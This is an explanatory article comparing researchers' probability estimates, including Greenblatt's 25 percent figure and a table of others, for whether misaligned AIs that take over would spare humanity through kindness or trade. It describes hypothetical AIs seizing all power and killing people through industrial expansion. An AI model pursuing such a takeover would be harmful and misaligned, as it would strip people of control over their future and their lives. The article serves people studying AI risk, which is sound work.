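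Part of the thread was about what the 2022 post claimed. Matolcsi predicted that a strong majority of readers, if polled, would say it meant that decision theory wouldn't save them or their loved ones. Habryka thought Soares was making a narrower claim, that someone pessimistic about alignment shouldn't become more optimistic because of game theory, since trade only spreads the benefits of success. Habryka agreed that the post would have been better with a section explaining this.

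After the private discussion of the $100 bet, Soares gave up his objection about leftover entropy and his view that almost no aliens would pay out of obligation. He still recommended that people expect "oblivion".

His question also differed from Matolcsi's. He was asking whether insurance contributes more to what people should expect to experience than aliens buying their stored minds, not whether it has any effect at all. He was often happy to mention that aliens might buy the minds, but he didn't think every warning about AI should include this. He compared doing so to always adding, when telling people to wear a seatbelt, that death might be impossible.

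In September 2025 Greenblatt published his notes for Redwood Research. He had first written them to explain why he expected many more deaths than someone else did, but they also bear on the debate about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He treats trade as one of several reasons for mercy and gives numbers for each stage of a takeover. Soares had not softened his public answer when he was later asked on the podcast Clearer Thinking whether superhuman AI would kill us all. He said yes, if people build it with anything like modern methods and today's understanding.

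### How Greenblatt gets to 25 percent

If misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, Greenblatt expects about half of the people alive to die, and he puts the chance of literal extinction at 25 percent.

If the AIs had no motive to spare anyone, he would expect their industrial expansion to kill everybody. He thinks there is an 85 percent chance that they have at least a small motive, and about a 20 percent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, for example because the AIs are impatient, are racing one another, or never get around to a minor priority. That leaves 0.85 × 0.8 = 68 percent, which he rounds to 70.

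He also gives a 30 percent chance that the motive is large, meaning that the AIs would spend more than a thousandth of their resources on keeping humans alive. After allowing for this, and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15 percent. He adds about 4 percent for AIs that want to kill people and about 5 percent for extinction caused by the takeover itself, which brings the total chance of extinction to roughly 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, which adds about 25 points to the expected share of deaths and brings it to his overall figure of half.

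The 85 percent covers the AI's own concern for humans, acausal trade, evidential cooperation, simulations and trade with aliens it meets later. Greenblatt lists these reasons separately but doesn't give a probability for each.

Very different views about trade would fit the same total of 85 percent. Suppose that the AI's own kindness and trade with outsiders could each give it a small motive to spare humanity, and that the two are independent. If kindness has a 50 percent chance of providing the motive, trade needs a 70 percent chance to bring the total to 85 percent. If kindness has an 80 percent chance, trade needs only 25 percent. Someone who then became convinced that no outsider would trade would drop from 85 to 50 percent in the first case, but only to 80 in the second.

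The two motives are also open to different objections. When Greenblatt posted the Redwood Research notes on LessWrong, a commenter compared the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, and who therefore buys only peaches rather than spending 1 percent of her money on apples. Similarly, an AI that slightly likes having humans around may prefer an extra galaxy every time, even when it has billions of them. Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he meant that the AI would be willing to spend between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources on humans.

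This is a serious problem for the idea that an AI would spare humanity out of kindness, but not for the idea that it would do so as part of a trade. Even a shopper who cares only about peaches will take an apple instead of a peach if she gets two peaches for doing so.

### Figures for trade alone

The table lists the main probabilities that people in the debate have stated. Those from 2024 are from the thread under Matolcsi's post.

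| Who and when | What the figure is for | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | An AI takeover kills billions | about 50% |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | Misaligned AI takes over | 35% |
| Matolcsi, 2024 | AI kills literally everyone | argues against "more than 80%" |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | Insurance among civilizations matters to whether humans survive | 35%, or 20% on Soares's view of the danger |
| A commenter, 2024 | Humans survive misalignment to a substantial extent through insurance, if nothing cheaper saves them | 30% |
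| The same commenter | Humans survive through something like evidential cooperation | 15% |
| The same commenter | Humans survive through other, similar schemes | 10% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Humans go extinct, given a takeover | 25% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | AIs have at least a small motive to spare humans, given a takeover | 85% |
| A reader of Greenblatt's notes | The AI cares a little because of its training | 1% |
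| The same reader | The AI cares because of trade with human branches | 1% |
| The same reader | The AI cares because of trade with aliens, acausal or ordinary | 5–10% |

Only two people in the table try to distinguish the kinds of trade, and they disagree widely. The reader of Greenblatt's notes agrees with Soares that humans in the surviving branches will have very little to bargain with, while the commenter who gave 30 percent thinks an AI can also trade with partners that only seemed possible beforehand.

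The commenter's 30, 15 and 10 percent shouldn't be added together. The 30 percent applies only if humans haven't already survived in some way that takes fewer resources, and it isn't clear whether the same condition applies to the other two.

Greenblatt gives two unrelated figures of 35 percent, one for the probability of a takeover and the other, which he called a wild guess, for whether insurance matters. The second leaves out much of what this debate calls trade, because it covers only insurance. It doesn't count cases where distant civilizations save humanity out of kindness, although they would still have to give the AI something in return, and for the AI that would be just as much a trade. In the exchange with Christiano, by contrast, kindness meant the AI's own concern for humans, which requires nothing in return.

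One participant in the 2024 thread identified the main point of dispute as the probability that a misaligned AI, after a takeover, would spare humanity for decision-theoretic reasons. Neither that participant nor Habryka, who argued the other side, gave a number in that exchange.

### Why the same number can mean different things

Some of the figures assume a takeover, and others include the chance that none happens. Someone who gives a takeover 85 percent and extinction after it 25 percent puts the chance of extinction by takeover at about 21 percent. Someone who gives 35 percent and 60 percent gets the same total but thinks the AI is much less likely to spare humanity after taking over. Greenblatt gave a takeover 35 percent in 2024 and extinction after one 25 percent in 2025, which multiply to about 9 percent if his view of the danger hadn't changed in between.

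Another response to Greenblatt's notes gives a 29 percent chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant kept in zoo-like conditions, an 8 percent chance that superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. These figures also cover outcomes without a takeover, whereas Greenblatt's expectation that half of people die assumes one. On his assumption, the response puts expected deaths at about 89 percent. The response's two sets of figures are consistent if the chance of a takeover is between about 33 and 42 percent and nearly all the deaths result from one.

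Matolcsi's 80 percent is the highest confidence he thinks people should have, and he offers no estimate of his own. As an overall probability, this limit excludes very little, because anyone who puts the chance of a takeover below 80 percent is already under it. It is a stronger claim if it assumes that a takeover has happened. Soares states no percentage of his own in the thread. Greenblatt took him to put the risk of takeover at about 85 percent, while Matolcsi described Soares and Yudkowsky as telling people that AI would kill their children with more than 90 percent probability.

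Christiano's 50 percent and Greenblatt's 50 percent measure different things too. If a takeover has a 50 percent chance of killing two billion of the world's eight billion people and otherwise kills nobody, the chance that it kills billions is 50 percent, but the expected share of people who die is 12.5 percent. If it has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone and otherwise kills nobody, both figures are 50 percent.

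The parties also disagree about who counts as dead. Greenblatt counts people whose brains an AI has scanned as alive only if they consented to the scan or would accept it on reflection. His figure for extinction covers the 300 years after a takeover and excludes humans whom an AI might later simulate without any causal link to people now living. Soares thinks "the AI kills us all" is a fair description even if the AI stores everyone's minds and might sell copies to aliens. So he and Greenblatt could expect the same outcome and still give very different probabilities of extinction.

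Greenblatt doesn't think these differences should change people's plans much. If someone came to expect a takeover to kill 25 percent of people instead of 90 percent, he thinks they would still have most of the same reasons to prevent it, because the survivors would have lost control of their future.
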